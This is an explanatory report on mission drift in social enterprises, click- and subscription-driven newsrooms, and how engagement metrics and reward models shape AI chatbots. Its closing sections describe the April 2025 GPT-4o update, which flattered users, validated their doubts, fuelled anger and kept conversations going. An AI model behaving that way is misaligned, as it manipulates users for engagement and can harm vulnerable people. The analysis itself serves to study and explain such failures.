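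Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, reports that when more borrowers defaulted than the Brazilian lender Avante had expected, its managers kept interest rates where they were and accepted lower profits. They expected new mobile technology to restore profitability within months, and it did. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than accepting a permanent loss would have been, but it shows that a lender under financial pressure need not pass the cost on to its clients.

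Competition may also have affected whether lenders drifted. *Banks and Microbanks* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2014) found that where ordinary banks were more widespread, microfinance lenders made smaller loans and reached more women. The pattern was strongest among lenders that relied on commercial funding and lent to individuals. Banks may have already taken the better-off clients, leaving poorer ones as the best opportunity for growth. Compartamos had little competition in Mexico, according to Armendáriz and Szafarz, so it was under less pressure to cut its rates or look for poorer clients.

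### Hiring, training and regular argument

Hiring is an obvious place to intervene if an organisation can drift because people who are good at raising revenue gradually replace everyone else. Battilana and Dorado (2010) compared two Bolivian microfinance lenders that took different approaches to hiring. One hired both former social workers, who stressed access to loans for the poor, and former bankers, who stressed repayment and interest, and the two groups came into conflict.

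The other lender, Los Andes, hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers responsible for both aims. It rewarded them for the combined work instead of setting separate social and commercial incentives. Battilana reports that Los Andes kept up both aims. With only two lenders, though, nobody can separate the effect of hiring beginners from that of the training, incentives or managers. Beginners also have no earlier professional standards to appeal to, so they might be less likely to object if the managers themselves drifted.

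Specialists can work well together if the organisation gives them a way to settle their disagreements. Battilana, Sengul, Pache and Model (2015) studied French work-integration enterprises, which hire long-term unemployed people, train them and sell what they produce. Time on the production line earns revenue and teaches workers a trade, but they may also need time with a social worker to solve a housing problem that would otherwise lead them to lose their next job. Social workers and production supervisors disagreed over how to divide workers' time between the two, sometimes so badly that they risked paralysing the enterprise.

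Using data from 2003 to 2007, the researchers found that an early emphasis on the social mission directly improved an enterprise's social results but also lowered its productivity, which in turn hurt those results. The indirect harm makes sense if sales help pay for the support. A founder who cares only about the mission may therefore serve it less well than one who also cares about productivity.

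The enterprises that did well both socially and commercially assigned social work and production to different staff, but brought the two groups together regularly to discuss trade-offs until they agreed. Battilana calls these meetings "spaces of negotiation". Separate roles ensure that someone is always responsible for defending the mission, and the meetings stop each group from pursuing its own goals without regard to the other's. Better management may also explain why these enterprises both succeeded and held such meetings.

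Smith and Besharov (2019) followed one organisation for a decade, long enough to see it correct itself. Digital Divide Data, founded in Cambodia in 2000, sells information technology services and employs disadvantaged people to provide them. In 2005 it set separate three-year goals for its two aims. It planned to develop 400 young leaders with technology skills and to cover the costs of the business from clients' payments. It tracked how many disadvantaged people it hired, how many staff left for other jobs and what each group earned, and it appointed a full-time director for the social mission.

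At one point these figures showed the board that the organisation had missed its social goals, and the board refocused on them. Without the figures, the shortfall might have gone unnoticed while the accounts looked healthy. Partners also helped, because local nonprofits trained the organisation's recruits and local companies bought its services, which gave outsiders a stake in each aim. This account of how an organisation can catch drift early is detailed, but a single case can't show how often the same measures fail elsewhere.

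Young organisations may need such measures soonest. Researchers studied Fairphone, an Amsterdam company that set out to make smartphones more ethically, from its founding until early 2015. According to RSM, the business school where some of them worked, the researchers found that the risk of drift is acute in a company's early years, when it is under pressure to sell and show growth. Fairphone responded by thinking of itself as a campaign that used a phone to prove its point. This gave it a reason to make a commercial product without treating sales as the purpose.

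### When the customers are the beneficiaries

Ebrahim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hybrid. In an integrated hybrid, the customers are the people the mission serves. Microfinance lenders are the standard example, since the same loan helps a poor borrower and earns interest. In a differentiated hybrid, sales to one group pay for work that benefits another. *Navigating Institutional Plurality* (Mair, Mayer and Lutz, 2015) describes one such company, Belu Water, a British firm that sells bottled water and passes its profits to a charity that provides safe water and sanitation.

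Each sale an integrated hybrid makes can also advance its mission, but the organisation may drift by changing whom it sells to, what it charges or what customers get for their money. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, mention companies that sell solar power on credit to homes without mains electricity, which could move into more lucrative markets, and a Berlin school that charges only better-off families, which could gradually admit more of the families who pay. In both cases the organisation would still sell the same thing, so outsiders might not notice the change. Investors can take their money elsewhere, but beneficiaries often have no alternative and so could do little about it.

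In a differentiated hybrid, the main risk is that the commercial side absorbs money and staff meant for the beneficiaries. This is easier to see in the accounts, but the beneficiaries have even less power to prevent it, since they don't buy anything and so can't threaten to stop buying. A separate commercial arm may protect the social work at first, but Wolf and Mair warn that the two sides tend to grow apart over time, and they doubt that such a split prevents drift in the long run.

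The boundary between differentiated and integrated organisations is less clear than the definitions suggest. Battilana treats work-integration enterprises as differentiated, because their customers are not the people they train. Wolf and Mair treat them as integrated, because the same work trains people and earns money. Both descriptions are accurate. The first draws attention to the risk that an enterprise might neglect its social workers to save money, and the second to the risk that it might start hiring only people who are already productive.

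An AI tutor sold to pupils' families is close to an integrated hybrid, although parents, rather than pupils, usually pay. The board would learn little about drift from the charity's budget, since nearly all the spending goes on the tutor. It would need to know which families subscribe, whether poorer ones are leaving and how much the children learn. If the charity raised the price and lost its poorest subscribers, revenue could rise without any change to the tutor.

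A charity that licenses its software to businesses and uses the income to offer free tutoring is a differentiated hybrid. Suppose the licences bring in $1 million and cost $700,000 to support, leaving $300,000 for free tutoring. If the charity spends $150,000 of that on new features requested by a large licensee, the tutoring budget falls by half. The managers may call this an investment, and they may be right, but the trustees can see the cut and ask when the money will come back. They could also reserve a fixed share of the surplus for tutoring.

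Software can make even this arrangement partly integrated. If businesses and pupils use the same AI model, and engineers retrain it to give the quick, complete answers that office workers want, pupils will get those answers too. No money would move between the programmes, so the accounts would not show the change. The charity would have to maintain a separate version for pupils, or test every new version on them before releasing it.

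### How 70 social enterprises set up their boards

In 2011, Mair and colleagues surveyed all 169 social enterprises in the network of the Schwab Foundation, which supports social entrepreneurs, and received 70 replies. The enterprises were 17 years old on average and earned about half of their income from sales. Each had already classed itself as for-profit, nonprofit or something in between.

| | For-profit | In between | Nonprofit |
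|---|---|---|---|
| Number of enterprises | 22 | 36 | 12 |
| Funders on the board | 62% | 28% | 27% |
| Beneficiaries on the board | 19% | 25% | 64% |
| Average number of board members | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Strategic decisions needing board approval | 77% | 71% | 53% |

The enterprises at either end mostly copied the usual board for their type. For-profits had small, powerful boards with seats for funders, while nonprofits had large boards with less control over decisions and seats for beneficiaries. Mair and colleagues call these enterprises "conforming" hybrids and the ones in between "dissenting" hybrids. Dissenting hybrids had large boards with wide powers and often gave seats to neither funders nor beneficiaries. Mair and colleagues think this may protect an enterprise from pressure by either group. It could also leave the board without anyone who has a strong reason to object when the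 balance between charity and business shifts.

The survey didn't measure drift or social results, so it can't show which kind of board works better. One of its examples suggests that organisations shouldn't be judged by structure alone. Mair and colleagues examined Compartamos as a dissenting hybrid, a type they consider more genuinely committed to both aims. Some of its board members represented commercial concerns and others social ones. Despite this apparent safeguard, Compartamos is the lender that critics most often accuse of abandoning its purpose.

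Wolf and Mair later argued that boards and special legal forms are too passive to prevent drift by themselves. They recommended that organisations keep restating their purpose, make hard-to-abandon commitments to outsiders, and check their direction through a series of small, concrete achievements. Digital Divide Data did something similar, but Wolf and Mair did not test their theory.

### Small organisations that survived

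None of these studies randomly assigned lenders or enterprises to different owners, boards or hiring policies. Mersland and Strøm came closest to isolating a cause, but they could not observe whether any particular poor client had lost a loan. The evidence for training, forums and social targets comes mostly from organisations that used them and did well. A convincing test would also look for organisations that adopted the same measures and drifted anyway.

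The samples also leave out many failures. Lenders usually paid for a rating because they wanted outside funding, and the Schwab Foundation chose enterprises that experts considered successful. An organisation that went bankrupt because it refused to raise prices would be missing from such data, and so might one that drifted so far it stopped calling itself a social enterprise. Leaving out these organisations makes keeping to a mission look less risky than it is and drift look less common.

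The difference in size also makes the findings harder to apply to AI labs. The median enterprise in the Schwab survey had an annual budget of $3.45 million, whereas the leading labs raise and spend billions. A social worker and a production supervisor can argue about a trainee they both know, but engineers at a large lab will never meet most of the people who use their models. Compartamos is the closest of these cases in scale. INSEAD's *Social vs. Commercial Enterprise* (2009) reports that it was worth more than $1 billion at the time of its share sale. The dispute there was about what owners should earn from poor customers, and better hiring or regular staff meetings could not have settled it.

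## What happened when newsrooms were steered by clicks and then by subscriptions?

Newspapers managed the conflict between income and purpose by having the business office sell advertising and subscriptions while the newsroom decided what to cover. This was meant to stop advertisers from buying favourable coverage, but it also left journalists knowing little about their readers. *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (Christin, 2014) quotes the historian Robert Darnton on working at the New York Times in the 1960s: "We really wrote for one another." *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) reports that researchers who observed newsrooms before the internet found that journalists took little interest in audience surveys or circulation figures. The journalists pictured a typical reader, often a relative, and trusted their colleagues to judge whether a story was good.

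Publishers didn't need to know which articles people read, because they sold the paper as a bundle. A reader paid for all of it, so nobody could tell whether the court reports or the crossword had persuaded them to buy it. Colleagues' approval was only a proxy for serving the public, and it could reward stories that impressed nobody but other journalists, but it had no direct link to income. Online advertisers paid according to how many people saw each page, so every article now had, in effect, its own revenue.

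### A dial that editors couldn't stop watching

Chartbeat, a New York company, sells a dashboard that shows publishers in real time what readers are doing on their sites. By 2015 its clients included 80% of the most-visited US publishers. Petre observed its offices from August 2013 to January 2014 and conducted 22 interviews with 16 employees. Chartbeat reviewed the quotations before publication and removed two, but did not see the analysis in advance.

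Chartbeat's dashboard prominently displayed "engaged time", the average time people spent engaged with a site's content, and the share of visitors who went on to a second page. It also separated new readers from returning and loyal ones. Chartbeat promoted these measures as a way to reward serious journalism. Publishers often ignored these better proxies, and many users mostly watched a dial showing how many people were on the site at that moment.

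Chartbeat was under commercial pressure too, since editors who found their numbers depressing sometimes gave up on the product before the free trial ended. Its staff tended to soften bad news. The dial could also let clients think well of their traffic, because it stopped at the maximum number of visitors they had paid to track. During a product test, one client with a limit of 2,000 told a Chartbeat employee that when the dial reached it, the team liked to imagine that the true figure was 2,450 or 5,150. Chartbeat knew that clients enjoyed this and treated it as part of the product's appeal.

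The company also chose not to tell editors where to put stories. Its employees often repeated an anecdote about a rival, Visual Revenue, whose software did make such recommendations. When the cardinals elected a new pope in 2013, the software recommended that the Sun, a British tabloid, place a story about the singer Katy Perry above the news from Rome. The Sun's digital editor overruled it and said such cases came up every day.

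### Gawker and the New York Times

Gawker Media, a network of blogs, made audience figures hard to ignore. Petre interviewed 30 of its writers, editors and executives and spent five days in 2014 observing the online group chats of two of its sites. One screen in the office ranked stories by how many people were reading them at that moment, and another ranked writers by how many people they had attracted in the past 30 days. Each site had a monthly growth target and received a bonus for beating it. Writers risked their jobs if their salary stayed above $20 for every 1,000 visitors their posts brought in. At that rate, a writer earning $5,000 a month needed 250,000 monthly visitors.

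Writers responded by repeating subjects that had done well and by posting as often as they could. Nobody could reliably predict a hit, so one writer compared posting to buying lottery tickets. This left less time for longer, reported features. Editors said they were glad to publish such features, but then had to find something else to make up the traffic.

Gawker's managers struggled to encourage work that was hard to measure. They wanted writers to talk with readers in the comments and get tips and sources from them, so they told writers to comment on at least 80% of their own posts. Some writers told Petre that a reply such as "great point!" was enough to meet the target. The managers then introduced a bonus for good participation, but they had no clear way to calculate it, and staff who were used to numbers doubted that it was fair.

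Many of Gawker's staff nevertheless said they had more editorial freedom there than they would have elsewhere, and some left for traditional publishers and came back. They could write whatever they liked as long as the traffic held up. Nearly everyone Petre asked said people had to be competitive to thrive there. This is some of the more direct evidence that a target affects who works at an organisation as well as what they do, although Petre did not follow the people who left for good.

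A. J. Daulerio, an editor at Gawker, tried to separate the two kinds of work by making one writer each day chase traffic by any means within a few rules, while the others worked on more substantial stories. Nieman Lab reported that his suggestions to the writer on duty included "dancing cat videos". This arrangement resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers.

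The New York Times used the same Chartbeat service but kept most of the figures from its reporters. Petre interviewed 20 of its staff between 2011 and 2015. Editors could see audience data and were free to ignore it. Reporters' annual reviews took account of how often their stories made the printed front page, but not of online traffic. Some editors feared that reporters would drift towards celebrity news if they saw the numbers. Others worried that reporters would misread the numbers or use them to challenge decisions, as when someone demanded a homepage spot because their story topped the most-emailed list. Family control gave the Times some protection from commercial pressure, which may have made the policy easier to keep than at a paper with impatient owners.

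### New York and Paris

Christin found that journalists under less commercial pressure cared more about clicks, which suggests that money is not the only reason to chase them. The research covered six online publications in the United States and France, with more than 400 hours of observation and about a hundred interviews. Christin's later book, *Metrics at Work*, focuses on two of them, a New York site it calls The Notebook and a Paris site it calls LaPlace. Both sites used the same analytics software.

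At The Notebook, editors used the figures to judge commercial success, which staff writers regarded as somebody else's job. French writers were much more preoccupied with clicks, although the French state heavily subsidises the news media. Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) explains that they took a large audience as a sign that they were influencing public debate. Stiglich (2021), reviewing the book, also points to management. The Notebook had clear roles and central authority, whereas each journalist at LaPlace had to work out what counted as good performance and could use clicks as a measure.

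The same figures also affected journalists within each newsroom differently. Those on less prestigious sections or without secure contracts relied on traffic to prove their worth, while those with status and stable jobs could dismiss it. Many journalists told Christin that they didn't care about page views, yet almost always checked whether they were in the top ten. Others found ways to resist, such as writing one piece of clickbait for every five articles to keep their average up.

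The two sites show that a number can become a target without any payment attached to it. Subsidies or donations would therefore not be enough to protect an organisation whose staff have no other way to tell whether they are doing well. Two sites are too few to show whether the difference came from the country, the management or the journalists.

### Did clicks change what readers saw?

Observers in a newsroom can see editors checking audience metrics, but they can't easily tell whether the news would have been different without them. For *On Metrics-Driven Homepages*, Zamith (2016) saved the homepages of 14 large US newspapers every 15 minutes for two months in late 2014 and compared the five most prominent stories with the five most viewed. At the median paper, only 22% of prominent stories became popular before editors moved them out of the top positions. The rest became popular too late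 to affect their placement or never became popular.

Zamith then examined the eight papers where popularity could have made a real difference. At seven of them, popular stories were 22% to 62% less likely than others to lose their prominent place in the next 15 minutes. At the eighth, they were 21% more likely to lose it. Climbing one place on the most-viewed list changed a story's homepage position an hour later by at most about a quarter of a place, and often moved it down. Editors may have assumed that most readers had already seen the story.

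Other studies of placement also found modest effects. *Audience Clicks and News Placement* (Lee, Lewis and Powers, 2014) tracked three New York news sites for two weeks. According to Zamith, it found that popularity raised a story's later prominence at one site, lowered it at another and made no difference at the third. Jonathan Bright and Tom Nicholls of the Oxford Internet Institute captured the front pages of five British outlets over six weeks. Stories on a most-read list had a 26% lower risk of removal, and the effect was larger at the quality papers than at the tabloids. These findings don't prove that clicks caused the decisions, because major events interest both editors and readers.

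Clicks seem to matter more for what journalists write next. *News selection criteria in the digital age* covers six months of reporting in five Dutch newspapers and found that three were more likely to follow up their most-viewed stories. In *Metrics in action*, Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) analysed 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 US outlets between 2015 and 2019. They found that audience reactions to a topic affected later coverage of it, but the size of the effect varied widely between outlets.

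Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim used rain and power cuts to test whether clicks lead to more coverage at a large Indian newspaper. Rain keeps people indoors and online, while power cuts keep them offline, so both change the number of clicks for reasons unrelated to a story's importance. Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton that about 700 extra clicks led to about three more days of coverage. The effect appeared only for hard news such as politics and business, and not for entertainment or sport. This doesn't fit the common fear that clicks mainly produce more celebrity stories. The method works only if rain and power cuts don't affect coverage in other ways, and heavy rain can be news in itself.

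### Paying writers by the view in Kenya

The strongest evidence comes from a Kenyan news site that tied some writers' pay to page views. Its founders set it up in 2014 to supply good local news and encourage civic participation, but it depended on advertising. For *Incentivizing Engagement* (2025), Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues randomly assigned 217 of the site's freelance writers to different contracts from September 2017 to January 2018. The site continued to pay 72 of them a flat 100 shillings, about 96 US cents, for each published article. It paid 74 by the view and let the other 71 choose between the two contracts.

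Under the pay-per-view contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. Between 400 and 800 views it earned 125 shillings per 1,000 views, and each 1,000 views beyond that added 12 shillings. An article with 800 views earned 100 shillings, the same as the flat rate, and one with 5,000 views earned about 150. The site set these rates so that writers who carried on as before would earn about the same on average. Editors checked that articles met a minimum standard and rated their quality without knowing which writers had which contract.

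| | Average with flat pay | Change with pay per view |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Earnings per writer per day | 62 shillings | −30 shillings |
| Preparation time | 31 minutes | +8 minutes |
| Share of articles on politics | 35% | +33 percentage points |
| Share of articles on national news | 38% | +19 percentage points |
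| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The site got about twice as many views while paying those writers about half as much. But its purpose was local news, and the local share of articles fell from 62% to 43% while each writer's total output fell from 0.62 articles a day to 0.16. Together, these figures imply that each writer's local output fell by roughly 80%, from about 0.38 articles a day with flat pay to about 0.07 with pay per view. Writers also used 17% fewer positive words in headlines, though not more negative ones. The researchers found signs that the articles themselves became more abusive, but these did not hold up in most of their further checks.

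The editors' ratings for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style did not change significantly. Quality control that checked one article at a time would have missed the loss, because it was in the articles that writers no longer submitted.

Writers at Gawker responded to traffic targets by posting more, but the Kenyan writers posted less, probably because they were paid differently. A salaried Gawker writer lost only a little time on a post that flopped, while a Kenyan writer on the new contract gave up a guaranteed 100 shillings for an article that might earn nothing.

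Balbuzanov and colleagues make this precise by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model so that writers choose how many articles to produce as well as how much effort to put into each. With a rate of β per view, the best effort per article is β/2c₁, where c₁ measures how costly effort is. The best number of articles is

n = (β/2c₂) × (β/4c₁ + m − ρβσ²/2),

or zero if that is negative. Here c₂ measures how quickly extra articles become a burden, m is the average number of views that an article gets with minimal effort, σ² is how unpredictable views are, and ρ is how much the writer dislikes risk. Paying by the view always raises effort in this model, but the last term reduces the number of articles when views are unpredictable and writers are cautious. The data fit this prediction. Writers who described themselves as averse to risk cut their output sharply, and those who liked risk hardly changed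 theirs.

Letting writers choose between flat pay and pay-per-view did not solve the problem. Only 31% of those with a choice took the pay-per-view contract, and the group as a whole published fewer articles without gaining any views. Many writers who were good at attracting readers stayed with flat pay.

The effects may not be as large elsewhere. Kenya's Supreme Court had just annulled a presidential election, and most of the gain in traffic came in the first three months, when interest in politics was unusually high. The two groups also affected each other. Writers on flat pay covered less politics during the experiment, perhaps because the other group submitted those stories first and editors rejected duplicates, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Even so, this experiment found the displacement that the trials of teachers' bonuses did not. The teachers had pupils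 in front of them and a curriculum to cover, whereas the Kenyan writers could drop local news altogether.

### From advertisers to readers

Subscriptions offered publishers a way to earn money from readers' satisfaction instead of their attention. In March 2011 the New York Times began charging people who read more than 20 articles a month on its website. Paywalls were still unusual four years later. Christin, writing for LSE (2015), described a few prestigious titles that had them and many more that relied on advertising and traffic.

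Publishers that sell subscriptions want to know which articles people read just before they pay, how far down the page they get, how many days a month they return and when they cancel. By 2018, The Wall Street Journal's software used more than 60 signals, including a visitor's device and location, to estimate how likely that person was to subscribe, and adjusted how much they could read for free. Some of the new measures had been on Chartbeat's dashboard for years. At an internal Chartbeat meeting that Petre observed, one employee described the aim as building a loyal audience that the client "can monetize in a variety of ways".

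Retention is usually a better proxy for good journalism than page views, because a misleading headline can attract clicks but is unlikely to persuade anyone to pay for another month. But the Times now sells its news together with games, recipes, sports coverage and product reviews, and a subscriber who renews for the crossword counts the same as one who renews for war reporting. The crossword may well pay for that reporting, as heart surgery seems to have paid for psychiatric care in US hospitals, but managers can't tell from the renewal rate which of the two is getting better.

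Subscribers also punish a paper for decisions they can see and dislike. When the Washington Post decided not to endorse a candidate in the 2024 presidential election, more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled within days, according to the US broadcaster NPR. Some would call that accountability, and others would say it discourages a paper from upsetting its readers. But subscribers can't cancel over an investigation the paper never began, because they don't know about it.

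Income from readers also does not automatically replace what advertising paid for. The economists Charles Angelucci and Julia Cagé studied French newspapers between 1960 and 1974, when advertising came to French television and took more income from national papers than from local ones. In 2019 they reported that the national papers had responded by producing less of the news that takes the most journalists to report, and by charging subscribers less. Their study concerns the loss of advertising rather than paywalls, but most publishers that turned to subscriptions faced both.

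The clearest new problem with subscriptions is that they exclude people who don't pay. In a 2013 study, the economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that visits fell by 51% when a US publisher put the websites of three local papers behind a paywall, with an especially sharp fall among young readers. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, found in 2025 that only 18% of people across 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the past year. A newspaper with a commercial purpose can accept that, but one whose stated aim is to inform the public has a problem that its subscription figures won't show.

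Some publishers ask their audience for money but keep their work free to everyone. Reuters Institute's *Micropayments for news have failed everywhere. Can they succeed in Kenya?* describes how Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative outlet, earned little from subscriptions and now asks for voluntary contributions at the end of documentaries on subjects such as fake fertiliser and medical negligence. This rewards the investigations themselves, but it probably also favours subjects that make viewers angry enough to give, which routine reporting on a county budget is unlikely to do.

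### AI as a writer and as a rival

Gawker's writers had limited time to write posts that drew traffic, and generative AI largely removes that limit. In late 2022 the technology site CNET began to publish financial explainers drafted by an AI tool. These articles can attract readers from search engines and earn the publisher a commission if those readers open an account. After outsiders noticed mistakes, CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41. A publisher that earns money from every page has a reason to produce as many as it can, even if readers value each one less.

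AI can also make unprofitable work cheaper. Chalkbeat and the Midcoast Villager, two US outlets, have used AI transcripts of public meetings to find sources and leads, according to the Nieman Foundation. The Kenyan writers abandoned this kind of local reporting when it stopped paying. Whether a newsroom uses AI for explainers or for council meetings depends largely on what its managers measure. Balbuzanov and colleagues leave open how writers with AI tools would respond to pay per view.

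AI also threatens the visits that both advertising and subscriptions depend on. Publishers have already faced a similar threat from social media. In 2018 the Reuters Institute studied 12 European news organisations and found all of them investing heavily in social platforms, even though Facebook had just changed its ranking to favour posts from friends over posts from publishers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents how Facebook later reduced the visibility of news further. In terms of resource dependence theory, publishers had come to rely on a resource that one company controlled and could withdraw.

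Search engines now answer many questions themselves. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of those visits. Some of this gap may arise because summaries tend to appear for queries that a short answer can settle. But publishers' own figures also suggest that fewer people are clicking through. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published Chartbeat data showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites had fallen by about a third in a year.

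Subscriptions do not fully protect a publisher from losing search traffic. If one in every 1,000 visitors from search subscribes, 3 million visitors bring in 3,000 subscribers. Losing a third of those visitors means 1,000 fewer subscribers, unless the remaining visitors are more likely to subscribe. Some publishers have turned to licensing instead. In 2025 the New York Times agreed to let Amazon use its articles in AI products for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. That is about 1% of the Times's revenue, so Amazon has little influence over the paper. A small publisher that relied on one such licence would be in a much weaker position.

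### What carries over to AI products

In most of these newsrooms, a person decided how much the traffic figures affected what readers saw. The Sun's editor could put the pope first, the Times could hide its traffic figures from reporters, and some writers whom Christin studied could write one piece of clickbait and then four other articles. When developers train a model to raise a metric, nobody makes that choice case by case. The small effects that Zamith found on homepages reflect editors' judgement as well as the metrics, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if an AI company trained its models on engagement.

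The Kenyan site is a closer comparison. Its writers chose their own subjects, faced only a light editorial check and earned more when the number rose. They changed what they covered within weeks, and ratings of individual articles did not reveal the change. Reviewers who grade an AI tutor's answers one at a time could also miss that it had stopped asking pupils to try a problem themselves. To notice, they would need to look at what the tutor does and no longer does across thousands of sessions.

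Other parts of the Kenyan result don't carry over to AI models. The writers cut their output because they disliked risking their income, and a model earns no income. Unlike publishers, developers can also put the same questions to the old and new versions of a model and compare the answers before anyone uses the new one.

An AI company could also copy the Times and keep revenue figures from the people who train its models, but this would be harder than it sounds. The journalists in Paris chased clicks mainly because they had no other measure of whether their work mattered. Engineers who can see daily usage but not whether users are better off could easily chase usage for the same reason.

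## How does a revenue target end up in the behaviour of an AI system?

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT's audience closely in early 2023, a few months after releasing it. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, wanted to know how many people used it each hour, day, week and month, so the company hired an audience measurement firm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Turley told them the move was controversial because some colleagues cared about impressive demonstrations and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

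Managers can use a revenue target to decide which version of a model to release. Engineers can also train a model on users' ratings of its answers. Either practice can lead a chatbot to flatter people or keep them talking, even if nobody asked for it.

### Choosing a version by its usage

Suppose a company wants 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Engineers can't act on that directly, so the product team picks a figure that moves within days, such as the share of users who return the next day. Engineers then train several slightly different versions of the model, give each to a random group of users, and compare how often each group returns. This is called an A/B test. Because the groups are random, a large difference between big groups almost certainly comes from the versions.

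These tests can detect small changes in an average but are bad at detecting harm to a few people. With 100,000 users in each group and a return rate of about 50%, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, so a gain of one point is easy to see. Suppose one version worsens the delusions of 70 people in its group. If all 70 stopped using the chatbot, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If they came back every day instead, that would raise the version's return rate and make it look better. Seventy is a realistic number. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, although that doesn't mean ChatGPT caused them.

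An A/B test only compares versions that engineers have made. But the winner usually becomes the starting point for the next round, so small changes add up, as they did with Khan Academy's tutor. If the more flattering version wins slightly more than half the time, the chatbot will be noticeably more flattering after a few years.

### Training a model on ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether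 they follow its written rules, and whether users like them.

People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

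P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The formula doesn't include why the rater preferred A. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, the flattering answer scores one point higher, and the chatbot will learn to flatter.

Raters may be contractors who follow written instructions or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users' clicks are more closely tied to revenue, because the person who rates the answer also decides whether to keep paying.

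How much flattery the chatbot learns also depends on how engineers weight the signals. For example, a candid answer might score 7 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 7 − 3w and the flattering answer's is 6 + 2w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.2, so engineers could turn a candid model into a flattering one while quality still made up most of the score.

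Training also optimises a proxy more heavily than A/B testing does. A product team compares a handful of versions, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction raises the score. This makes the score more likely to stop reflecting the goal it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to it that had each looked beneficial alone. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

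OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. Memory also seemed to add to it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

Before a release, OpenAI tested the new model with sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also ran safety tests, mostly to find ways that a malicious user could do harm. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it came across, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test that recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

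The test questions and the A/B test both gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and they released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

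OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes address the specific failure, because a tester who felt uneasy about a model would now have a formal way to stop its release.

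OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This planned remedy is less reassuring because it depends on people tiring of flattery. If they keep coming back for it, a long-term measure will reward it as well.

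### What employees told reporters

In its statements, OpenAI describes a mistake in interpreting feedback and doesn't mention a business target. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to employees, the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH's replies did too much to keep conversations going, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

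The rollback also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from March that was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. But GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises.

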